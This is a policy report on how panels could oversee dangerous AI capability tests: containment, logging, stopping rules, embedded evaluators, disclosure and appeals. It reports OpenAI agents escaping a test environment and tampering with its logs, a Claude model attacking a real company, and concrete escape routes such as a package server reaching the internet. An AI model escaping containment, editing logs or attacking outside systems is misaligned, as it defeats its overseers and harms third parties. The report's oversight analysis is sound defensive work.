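The easiest useful condition to meet is the isolation check before a test starts. Somebody who didn't build the environment should try every available route out of it, and repeat the check whenever the configuration changes. The check can't reveal a software flaw that nobody knows about, like the one OpenAI's agents used, so the tester also needs a monitor outside the test machine that cuts the connection when unexpected traffic appears.

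The tester should also keep complete logs of what the model was asked, what it wrote, which commands it ran and which addresses it tried to contact. The logs must be stored where the model can't change them, because OpenAI's agents tampered with logs during their escape. The tester could also send the panel a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file later. The fingerprint can't prove that the log was complete when the fingerprint was made.

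It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident more than six months after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would never have found a similar one. But a log of a successful test may contain a working attack or a pathogen design, and if a security firm ran the test, the log may describe a client's weaknesses. A reasonable rule would keep full logs for at least a year in encrypted storage that only a few named people can access, then delete the dangerous content and keep a record of what happened.

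Stopping rules have to be precise enough for a machine to apply, because staff in the middle of a test want to see how it ends. Confirmed contact with an outside computer should halt the whole campaign until the panel has heard what happened. An unconfirmed alarm should automatically pause only the run that raised it, until a person has looked at it. If the monitor raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless runs, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless campaign of 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rule that halted the campaign at the first alarm would therefore stop most harmless campaigns of that size, and staff would soon learn to switch the monitor off.

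Drug trials offer a model for who that person should be. Many have a data monitoring committee, independent of the sponsor, that reviews results during the trial and can recommend stopping it.

### What software can enforce

Software can enforce some of these conditions without anybody's goodwill, as the table shows.

| Condition | What software can enforce | What depends on trust or inspection |
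|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Block tasks outside the approved list | What people later do with the results |
| People | Require identity checks and limit the number of accounts | Whether an approved user passes results to others |
| Place | Run the model only on approved machines and block outside traffic | Whether another copy of the model exists |
| Security | Scan for known faults before each run | Physical access, and faults nobody knows about |
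| Duration | End access on a set date | Whether the tester kept outputs |
| Reporting | Alert the panel when the monitor is triggered | Incidents the monitor misses, and an honest account of the cause |
| Withdrawal | Cut off an outside tester | Whether a developer stops testing its own model |

Software restricts a tester only if someone else controls it. A security firm that uses a model on Anthropic's servers can't extend its own access or turn off the logging, but Anthropic can do both when it tests its own models. Developers test their most capable models in their own buildings long before release, so for those models nearly everything in the middle column is only the developer's promise unless an outsider holds the controls or watches the people who do.

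### Evaluators inside the companies

Resident evaluators are outside experts who work within a company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual testing of a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and gains work if companies accept this argument, but the timing of the 2026 accidents supports it, since the models in two of them were internal versions.

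In October 2026, Anthropic announced the most generous arrangement so far. Six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that this includes company equipment, office space and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic has no veto, but the company can require redactions of certain sensitive material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

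In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. The terms OpenAI signed in November appear much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The details below come mostly from the assessors' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

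| Evaluator and company | Access and scope | Right to publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, employee-like access | Yes, without a veto | Certain sensitive material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert oversight | Two reports | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
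| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | Yes | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings | Findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

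OpenAI can also ask all four to delay publication. Apollo Research may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

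Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the restrictions. OpenAI must approve individual staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The worst term for anyone interested in dangerous tests is the ban on publishing results about internal models, since developers test those models before the public knows they exist. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

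Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since a six-week visit can show whether the company's tests are good but not whether the company is still following a stopping rule in month seven.

Redactions can also remove most of the evidence an outsider would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions and described what it had left out, so readers know that the evidence exists but can't weigh it.

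Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, then asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the material could help other AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent the company from sharing it confidentially, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

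Byrne's argument is strong, and a panel could settle the matter in advance through the conditions of every exemption. Resident evaluators would have to send the panel their unredacted findings on the approved test, and the panel, instead of the company, would rule on disputed redactions. Evaluators would also report a breach to the panel within 24 hours without asking the company first. A company would object that every extra reader could leak the findings, so perhaps only two or three cleared members should see the full version.

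Payment is a smaller problem than access. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no money for its assessments but uses access and tokens that companies provide, and Transluce's terms are similar. If the panel's conditions guaranteed access, a company could not withdraw it after an unfavorable report.

Evaluators need security conditions of their own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to get internal data through a part of its systems it had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near-misses. METR has strict internal rules, including six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But a small non-profit that holds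 secrets from several AI developers is an attractive target, so a panel should have somebody test an evaluator's security before allowing it to take part in a dangerous test.

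## Publishing decisions and hearing appeals

A panel for dangerous tests would see material that almost nobody else may read, so outsiders could judge the panel only by what it published. Refused applicants would also need to know the panel's reasons to show that a decision was wrong.

### What panels publish

The English panels on patient records are the most open of the older bodies. The Health Research Authority had posted the minutes of the Confidentiality Advisory Group's 11 December 2025 meeting by 19 December. It also publishes a register of approved projects, which the 2002 regulations provide for, so patients can look up who has permission to use their records.

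NHS England publishes similar minutes for its Advisory Group for Data. The minutes of the August 2025 meeting name everyone who attended, including observers, and give numbered comments on each application. On one of the Takeda studies, for example, the group wanted the application to state clearly that Takeda makes the drug under study. These comments let readers see what the group noticed and what it may have missed. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, apparently reads the minutes, since it keeps copies on its website.

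The group discussed two items that day in a confidential session. One was Foresight, an AI model that researchers had been training on NHS records, which had annoyed family doctors' representatives. The minutes record only the title, the speaker, that he gave an update, and that one member had some involvement with the subject through her job at a hospital trust. Outsiders can check who took part and what interests they declared, but can't read the discussion.

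Ethics boards publish much less. American rules require a board to keep minutes with the votes, the reasons for a refusal and a summary of disputed issues, but not to publish them. In the UK, the Health Research Authority posts a short summary of each study with the committee's opinion, but not the minutes. Boards publish less partly because drug companies don't want rivals to read their trial plans.

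American biosafety committees, which review work with genetically altered organisms, now have to be more open than ethics boards. Since June 2025 NIH has expected institutions it funds to post these committees' minutes as soon as members approve them, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). NIH also posts the committees' membership lists. A university may therefore have to explain publicly why it let a scientist alter a virus, but not why its ethics board approved a drug trial on people.

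### Three cases in five years

The US review of the most dangerous pathogen research was far more secretive. Under a 2017 framework, agencies within HHS had to refer a proposal to a departmental review group if the project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is roughly a germ that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more contagious or harmful. The group then advised the agency, which could ignore the advice.

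By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). All three came from NIH's infectious disease institute and concerned influenza. Two were bird flu projects from 2013 that the 2014 funding pause had stopped, and the group's 2018 review let them continue. The group would have accepted the third with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods the framework did not cover.

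By July 2025, four projects had been referred for review. Researchers changed three of them or dropped parts to get funding, and the fourth was not funded. NIH was supporting 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most would not have qualified for the review because they did not involve enhancing a pathogen. But with so few referrals, either the definition was very narrow or agencies were failing to apply it, and outsiders could not tell which.

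GAO suspected that the wording of the criteria kept some projects from being referred. One expert told GAO that some readers could take "reasonably anticipated" to mean more likely than not and others to mean certain. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. Publishing the group's decisions would not have revealed this problem, because the group never received the missing cases. A panel also needs to publish how many projects people considered referring but did not.

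HHS had published the eight review criteria, such as the lack of an equally effective and safer method, but not how the group applied them. It had also listed the disciplines the group should include but hadn't disclosed the members' qualifications. GAO couldn't tell whether the reviewers had the expertise they needed.

The US biosecurity board judged the reviewers more favorably. NSABB's *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023), a copy of the board's English report posted online under a French title, concludes that the group appeared to have the right expertise and a process that allowed open discussion while protecting sensitive information. The board also wanted more transparency, to earn the public's trust. The two verdicts are compatible, since the board evidently knew enough about the reviewers to vouch for them and the public did not.

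According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO asked HHS to share non-sensitive information about the review with researchers and Congress. HHS described the four projects in general terms on a website, but by December 2025 it had not carried out the 2023 recommendations.

Security explains only part of this secrecy. HHS agencies already reported the outcomes of their dual-use reviews, and the precautions they required, to the president's homeland security adviser. FDA officials told GAO that they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at two other agencies supported publishing more, and suggested figures such as the number of proposals refused because of risk. The programme that licenses work on select agents already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year. HHS could probably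 have published similar figures for its dual-use reviews without helping anyone make a weapon.

### The replacement

The July 2026 policy addresses several of these complaints. Besides the yearly public report, the U.S. government requires the single review body to write a charter and criteria, provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

The wording allows considerable secrecy. It does not require the names to be made public. The yearly report must cover the body's recommendations but need not cover whether the agencies followed them, and the body may leave out confidential business information and anything that threatens security. A fuller set of yearly reports, with suggested changes to the process and information on privately funded research, goes only to White House officials.

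It is unclear whether the government met its October deadline for setting up the body. Even if it did, the first yearly report would not be due until about October 2027, so nobody can yet compare the new body's openness with the old group's.

### When a decision gives away the secret

Publishing a decision on a dangerous AI test can help an attacker even if the decision contains no technical detail. Suppose a criminal group could make $300 million by breaking a certain cipher, and an attempt would cost $50 million. If the group thinks an attempt has a 10% chance of working, its expected revenue is $30 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't try. A panel then publishes its reasons for restricting a test, which reveal that a model has already broken the cipher. If the group now puts its chance at 50%, its expected revenue rises to $150 million, and the attempt looks worthwhile.

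In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

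Even so, the statement contained information useful to attackers. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards (newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers), and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on one family of those methods. Each of these details reassures some people but also helps attackers rule out places to look. The companies could hardly have said less, though, because people need to know which kinds of encryption are weak in order to replace them. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

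Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks in detail. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other works on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. A panel could adopt this distinction as a rule and publish methods unless they put a live system at risk.

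The government's role in December is less clear. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, asked both companies to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story reprinted in The Jerusalem Post, cites sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused, and that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The joint statement mentions neither the request nor a pause.

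If these reports are right, the companies are subject to a prohibition with no published criteria, no end date and no way for a researcher to apply for an exemption. OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the government's role on a podcast, saying that code-breaking is a huge national security issue. He may well be right that the decision belongs to the government, but that isn't a reason to make it without published rules.

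Encryption may not be the only field affected. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime, but thinks the government handled the encryption findings well.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes cooperation with the security agencies and calls careful handling of dangerous findings essential. She argues that people trust modern encryption largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay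 inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

Her distinction works if a company can keep a finding secret while others repair their systems. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. If that fear is justified, a discovery creates a risk even if nobody publishes it, which is some reason to delay the research until the company has better security. But if foreign laboratories are likely to find the weaknesses soon anyway, a pause mostly delays defenders. A panel would have to estimate both how secure the company is and how soon foreign laboratories would find the weaknesses, but it could inspect only the company's security.

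### Graded disclosure

A panel can avoid much of this conflict by deciding when to release each kind of information, rather than publishing or withholding the whole decision. The table shows one possible schedule.

| Information | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members, their interests, the criteria and the rules | Before the first case | Hardly any use to an attacker |
| Totals of applications, approvals, refusals, late cases and projects screened out | Every three months | Shows whether the panel works without describing any test |
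| Applicant, broad field, decision and general conditions | When the company releases the model, or after a year at the latest | Protects unreleased products but not indefinitely |
| Reasons, including what the model could do | When defenders have fixed the weakness, or when the ability is already common | Attackers gain little by then |
| Prompts, working attacks, pathogen designs and secret intelligence | Only to a cleared auditor | May stay dangerous for decades |

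Publishing members' names could make them targets for spies, which is a reason to give them security training and keep the most dangerous files off their own computers. Keeping the names secret would be worse, because outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest.

Totals can also identify a case if the numbers are small. A total of four referrals in eight years comes close to describing individual cases, and a report of one refusal in biology last quarter might point to a particular company. Health-data bodies suppress small counts in published tables so that nobody can recognise a patient. For the same reason, an AI panel could combine fields or quarters until each figure covers at least five cases.

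Applicants will ask for every delay they can get, so the panel should decide on delays itself and write down the reason for each one. The auditor would then check those reasons against the full files and publish how many decisions the panel was withholding and how many of those it should have released. Somebody other than the panel should appoint the auditor, who needs enough technical knowledge to disagree with the panel.

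If a panel normally explains its decisions within a month but withholds its reasons for one, people will guess that the model did something alarming. The panel can make this harder to infer by releasing all its reasons in batches twice a year and delaying some harmless ones by a batch, but a long delay will still attract attention.

### Does publication change anything?

GAO argues that publishing more about pathogen reviews would increase public trust, and the biosecurity board agreed, but neither measured the effect. There seems to be no good evidence on exemption panels, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of committee.

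In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, which it then began publishing with a five-year delay. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement in meetings afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that newer members came better prepared but also moved closer to the consensus, and judged the overall effect to be positive. Losing dissent would be more worrying on a safety panel, where one member may be the only person who has noticed a fault.

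Publicity can also make it harder to recruit members. The *BMJ* ran a randomised trial in which it told some of its peer reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. Their reviews were no better than the others and took longer to write, and more of the people invited declined to take part. This is a serious concern for a panel that already struggles to find independent experts.

A sensible compromise is to publish reasons and vote counts without attributing remarks to individuals. NHS England's minutes mostly do this, presenting nearly every comment as the view of the whole group. Members who disagree should be able to publish a dissent, as the minority did in the bird flu case, and choose whether to sign it.

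The effect on trust is even less certain. England's health data body began publishing a register of its data releases in 2014, during a public row over a plan to pool family doctors' records, and the government still had to abandon the plan in 2016. The register appeared only after newspapers had reported releases that patients didn't know about, so it was a poor test of what openness can do from the start. It does suggest that a panel shouldn't wait for a scandal before publishing its decisions.

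### Challenging a refusal

Under the American Common Rule, an ethics board that refuses a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond in person or in writing. The same board then considers the response. The rule provides no outside appeal, and the institution can't overrule a refusal.

Researchers can, however, take the study to another board. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring applicants to tell a new board about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006. This informal appeal is worse than a formal one because the second board may never learn what worried the first.

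In the UK, a researcher who gets an unfavourable opinion can revise the study and apply again, or appeal and have a different committee consider the same application. An appeal protects applicants from one eccentric committee, but it also gives them a second chance that depends partly on which committee they get. In the premature baby trial, three of the 12 committees refused. If one of those three had been the trial's only committee, and an appeal had gone at random to one of the other 11, the chance of approval would have been 9 in 11, or 82%, without any new evidence. The same calculation for the herbal medicine trial, where six of 15 committees refused, gives a 9 in 14, or 64%, chance of avoiding a second refusal.

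For a dangerous test, an appeal body should therefore overturn a refusal only if it finds an error in the first decision, such as a misread test plan or a precaution that the panel overlooked. A different judgment of the risk should not be enough. This is harsh on an applicant whose panel happened to be cautious, but the people harmed by a wrong approval had no say in it.

Applicants for English patient records can also revise a rejected plan and apply again, or ask a court for judicial review, normally within three months. A judge checks whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational, and usually sends a faulty one back to be made again. Judges can readily assess whether a panel followed its own rules, but would struggle to assess whether a test network was secure.

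The 2026 American pathogen policy does not provide for appeals against the review body's recommendation. A scientist could modify the project and resubmit it, as most scientists in the old review did. Suing over federal research money is difficult. In an emergency ruling in August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to cancelled NIH grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money, while a challenge to the policy behind the cancellations could go to an ordinary federal court. A researcher might therefore need two lawsuits to restart one project.

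AI companies offer even less. Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's contract describes an appeal, and since both companies can end access at their sole discretion, a customer who sued would find little to enforce. A company subject to a government order can have just as little recourse, as Anthropic did in June.

Secret evidence makes a fair appeal harder but not impossible. Since the late 1990s, British courts have used special advocates in some national security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret material and argue for the person who can't see it, though they generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. An AI company could use a special advocate to contest an intelligence report about its model. The advocate would need a technical expert with the same clearance, since a lawyer alone might not notice that weaker models could do what the report describes.

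### Challenging an approval

None of these routes helps the people a test might hurt, who would usually learn of the test too late to appeal. If only applicants can appeal, appeals can overturn refusals but not approvals, so each round can only make the system more permissive.

The American rule that lets an institution stop an approved study is a partial remedy. An AI panel could give a similar power to a public advocate with security clearance, who would read every approval and have five working days to demand a second review before the test began. If the advocate challenged ten of 100 approvals a year, the panel would have ten more reviews to do, and the other 90 applicants would wait an extra week even though their approvals went unchallenged. A shorter window for routine tests in an approved environment would reduce that delay.

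## A worked application to an AI testing panel, and the alternatives

The following example is invented. A non-profit evaluator with 40 staff wants to find out whether a developer's next model could take over a company's computer network without human help. It asks the panel to let it run 500 agents for 14 days against a copy of a real logistics firm's network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Each agent is a running copy of the model that can type commands and use software.

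The panel has nine members, including two lay people, and employs its own engineers. A public advocate with security clearance can demand a second review of any approval.

### From application to decision

The evaluator has to apply because the developer's previous model scored above the panel's hacking threshold and the task is to attack a computer system. Being sure the network is sealed does not exempt the evaluator. The developer signs the application too, because the model runs on its servers and only its staff can switch off the safeguards.

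A clerk returns the application on day 2 because it lacks a record showing that an attempt to reach the internet from the test machines failed. The evaluator supplies the record on day 4. The panel has never seen this test network, so the case goes to a full meeting instead of the fast route.

Two members declare a connection to the developer or the evaluator. One runs a university laboratory that gets free use of the developer's models, and an official outside the panel rules that she may answer questions but not join the discussion or vote. The other worked for the evaluator until two years ago and has no remaining financial tie to it, so he may vote. The evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill, so the panel will require it to send the unredacted results to the panel and the developer at the same time.

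Two of the panel's engineers then spend four days trying to get out of the test network, and succeed. The copy includes a server that supplies software packages, and when a package is missing, the server fetches it from the public internet. The evaluator missed this route because it had only tried to open outside websites. It replaces the server with one that holds a fixed set of packages.

The test network needs one outside connection to carry text between the agents' commands, which run inside it, and the model, which runs on the developer's servers. Moving the model's files to the evaluator would remove the need for this connection, but the evaluator is a small non-profit, and thieves could steal the files from it. The panel therefore leaves the files with the developer and requires a relay that passes only text in a fixed format and records all of it.

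The panel also asks whether any passwords in the copied network still work. The evaluator finds that some do, so an escaped agent could have used them to log in to the logistics firm's real systems. The evaluator has to replace every password and key, and give the machines addresses ending in ".test", which the internet's naming system reserves so that they never lead to a real site. In 2026 a Claude model attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target, and reserved addresses make that mistake much less likely.

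The panel next asks why the test needs 500 agents. The evaluator replies that a large group may find weaknesses that a few agents would miss. That's a fair reason, but if 50 agents can take over the network, the evaluator has its answer and the other 450 would add only risk. The panel allows 50 agents for 14 days, and 500 only if the 50 fail to take over the network.

Before either run, ten agents will work for two days as a pilot, which is likely to expose common faults but very unlikely to expose rare ones. If each agent had a 10% chance per day of getting out, the chance of at least one escape in the pilot's 20 agent-days would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the chance were 1 in 7,000 per agent per day, the full run of 7,000 agent-days would produce one escape on average, but the pilot would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem.

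The number of alarms also depends on the number of agents. With one false alarm per 1,000 agent-hours, 500 agents would set off about 12 a day, and 50 agents about one. Keeping one person on watch day and night takes about five staff, and keeping two takes nine, nearly a quarter of the evaluator's workforce. The evaluator had planned to have engineers on call from home at night, but the panel requires somebody to be on watch throughout, and two people for the larger run.

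Finally, the panel asks the developer what it will do if the model succeeds. The test is much less useful if the developer would release the model unchanged. The developer commits in writing that if the agents take over the network, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards.

The panel approves the smaller plan seven to one. The lay member who votes against it doubts that the developer will keep its promise if a rival releases a similar model first. The panel can't enforce the promise, but it will publish it when the model comes out so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps it.

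| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The application arrives |
| 2 to 4 | The clerk returns it, and the evaluator supplies the missing record |
| 7 | The official rules on conflicts of interest |
| 8 to 11 | Engineers inspect the test network |
| 14 to 18 | The panel sends its questions, and the evaluator answers |
| 23 | The panel meets and votes |
| 24 | The decision letter goes out |
| 31 | The public advocate's five working days end without a challenge |
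| 35 to 36 | Ten agents run as a pilot |
| 38 to 51 | 50 agents run |
| 56 to 69 | 500 agents run, if the 50 failed |
| 100 | The permission ends and the final report is due |

Assuming the panel has no queue, permission takes 31 days, the same as the Confidentiality Advisory Group's median for full research reviews in 2025.

### What the case costs in staff

The panel's work would plausibly take 140 hours. The engineers would need 60 hours, the case officer 20, the two members who study the application closely 20 in total, and the other seven members 21 in total. The clerk, the advocate and an inspector who visits after the run would need the remaining 19. This is nearly seven times the roughly 21 hours per application for English ethics committees, mostly because the work includes trying to break out of the network.

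At the low guess of 100 testing campaigns a year, and 1,600 working hours per person, the panel would need about nine full-time people, four of them engineers. At the high guess of 1,200 campaigns, with 80% on a fast route that takes 20 hours per case, it would need about 33. Members couldn't do this as unpaid volunteers, because each would work more than a day a week at the low guess and about two-thirds of their working year at the high guess.

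### Publication and renewal

The panel first reports the case as one approval in its quarterly totals. It names the evaluator and the developer when the model goes on sale, or after a year if it has not gone on sale by then. The logistics firm gets the findings immediately, because the logs show how to break into its systems. The panel publishes its reasons for the approval after the firm has fixed the weaknesses.

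Suppose the evaluator later wants to test the developer's next model on the same network. The engineers spend a day repeating their escape attempts, and three panel members decide the case by correspondence in about ten days. The panel would return to a full review if the new model were much more capable, or if any agent had reached an outside computer during the original test.

### A laboratory that wants lasting access

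In the other invented case, a university laboratory with 12 researchers asks for three years' access to a biology-capable model with loosened safeguards to design antiviral drugs. The laboratory can't list its questions in advance. If each researcher asks 20 questions a day on 220 working days a year, the laboratory will send 52,800 questions annually.

The laboratory has no test network to inspect, and the main danger is how someone might use the answers, perhaps years later. The evaluator's agents could do harm during a known two-week period, and cutting their connection would stop them. Cutting off the laboratory would prevent further questions, but the researchers would still have the answers they had already received.

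The panel should write a standard that staff can apply to this request in about five days, rather than judge it individually. Staff would check the lead researcher's identity, the university's approval, the laboratory's biosafety record and the general purpose. Access would last one year, like an approval for American genetic data, and the university would have to close a researcher's account on the day they left. If the laboratory wanted help with something the standard excluded, such as changing which animals a virus infects, the panel would consider an exemption for that project.

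At three hours per application, 5,000 laboratories would keep about nine people busy. At 140 hours each, they would need more than 400.

After that, monitoring matters more than the original decision. Suppose five of the 5,000 laboratories contain someone trying to make a weapon, and the monitor catches four of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 50 innocent laboratories along with those four. A flag should therefore lead to a quick inquiry and perhaps a pause, but it isn't enough evidence for a ban.

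### Who has proposed something similar

The most restrictive proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous AI research. A technical body would define the prohibited research, and inspectors would check that permitted medium-scale training used only approved methods. According to the paper, the research ban would be easier to police because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, are able to do the research.

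Experts under such an agreement would have more power than any panel described so far, because their definition would decide what a whole field could study. The approved list would work as a class exemption. Safety tests would be the difficult cases, because evaluators often train a model further on the dangerous task to find out what it can do, and a better way of doing that could also be a step towards a more capable model. An exemption panel could decide those cases one at a time.

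MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies such strictness by arguing that a catastrophe would probably follow if anyone anywhere built a superhuman AI. If that's right, no exemption for building one could be worth the risk, but exemptions for testing existing models might be.

Managed access to biological AI has support within the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* in 2025. The taxonomy lists access controls among the safeguards against using a model to make a bioweapon, and cites human genomics as a precedent. It describes releasing a model to verified researchers before a wider group, checking users' identities, and limiting some abilities to recognised institutions. In July 2025 the Forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed, but by late 2026 Anthropic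 and OpenAI were both using them.

In these schemes the developer's staff make the decisions, and outside experts at most advise on the design. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has also promoted managed access for specialised biological design tools. University groups build many of these tools and have nobody to vet users, so a shared body of experts would probably help them more than it would help OpenAI.

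RAND, an American research organisation, has designed an independent review entity for the narrower problem of whether its own biosecurity centre should publish a hazardous finding. Under the scheme in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a five-by-five grid converts the two scores into one of four risk levels. Low-risk work goes ahead, high-risk work may continue without publication of its methods or data, and in rare cases the work stops. The lead researcher and the organisation's leaders have set roles, and the review entity is meant to keep their judgements consistent.

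Atanda and colleagues want reviews before, during and after a project, which is better than waiting for a finished paper, as the biosecurity board had to in the bird flu case. They also say that few biosecurity projects go through government review because it is slow and opaque. But they acknowledge that their scheme relies heavily on self-regulation. The grid may also be too coarse for tests that could cause a disaster. Reviewers would probably give accident probabilities of 0.05% and 0.2% the same score, although the difference can decide whether a test is worth doing.

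Other proposals take drug regulation as their model. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown they were safe and effective. In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether this approach would suit the most advanced AI models. They found that it fits badly in several ways, including that the product is hard to define and the harm it could do is deeply uncertain.

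These criticisms mostly concern approving a product for sale. The FDA also controls the tests, which is closer to what an AI panel would do. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must send the FDA its plan and may start after 30 days unless the agency stops it. The agency's own scientists review these plans, and committees of outside experts mainly advise on whether to approve finished drugs. In 2020 none of the 11 outside experts who considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, voted that its main trial was good enough evidence of benefit. The FDA approved it the next year, and three members of the advisory committee resigned.

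### Alternatives to a panel

Accreditation is probably the cheapest alternative. An inspector checks an evaluator's staff, security and procedures once every few years, and the evaluator then runs whatever tests it likes. This suits a field that needs many tests at short notice. But accreditation alone would probably not have prevented the 2026 accidents, because the faults lay in particular test environments and set-ups, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which are among the most experienced testers in the world, would presumably all have passed. British law on animal experiments combines accreditation with case review by requiring separate licences for the place, the person and the project. An AI panel could do the same, so that members would not have to consider an evaluator's background checks in every application.

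Governments could run the dangerous tests themselves. Their staff can see secret intelligence about attackers, don't sell the model, and can keep private the findings that a company might be tempted to advertise. But developers need to test unfinished models constantly, and no government laboratory could do all of that testing. AISI's accident in July also shows that government testers need outside review as much as companies do.

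Letting companies use their own discretion and auditing them later is close to the present system. Its main advantage is speed, since the people who know the model best can test it on the day it finishes training. Frequent testing also makes models safer. But an audit comes after any harm and can miss what happened, as Anthropic's first search of its own records did. Discretion is reasonable for tests below the panel's threshold, where an undetected mistake would do limited damage.

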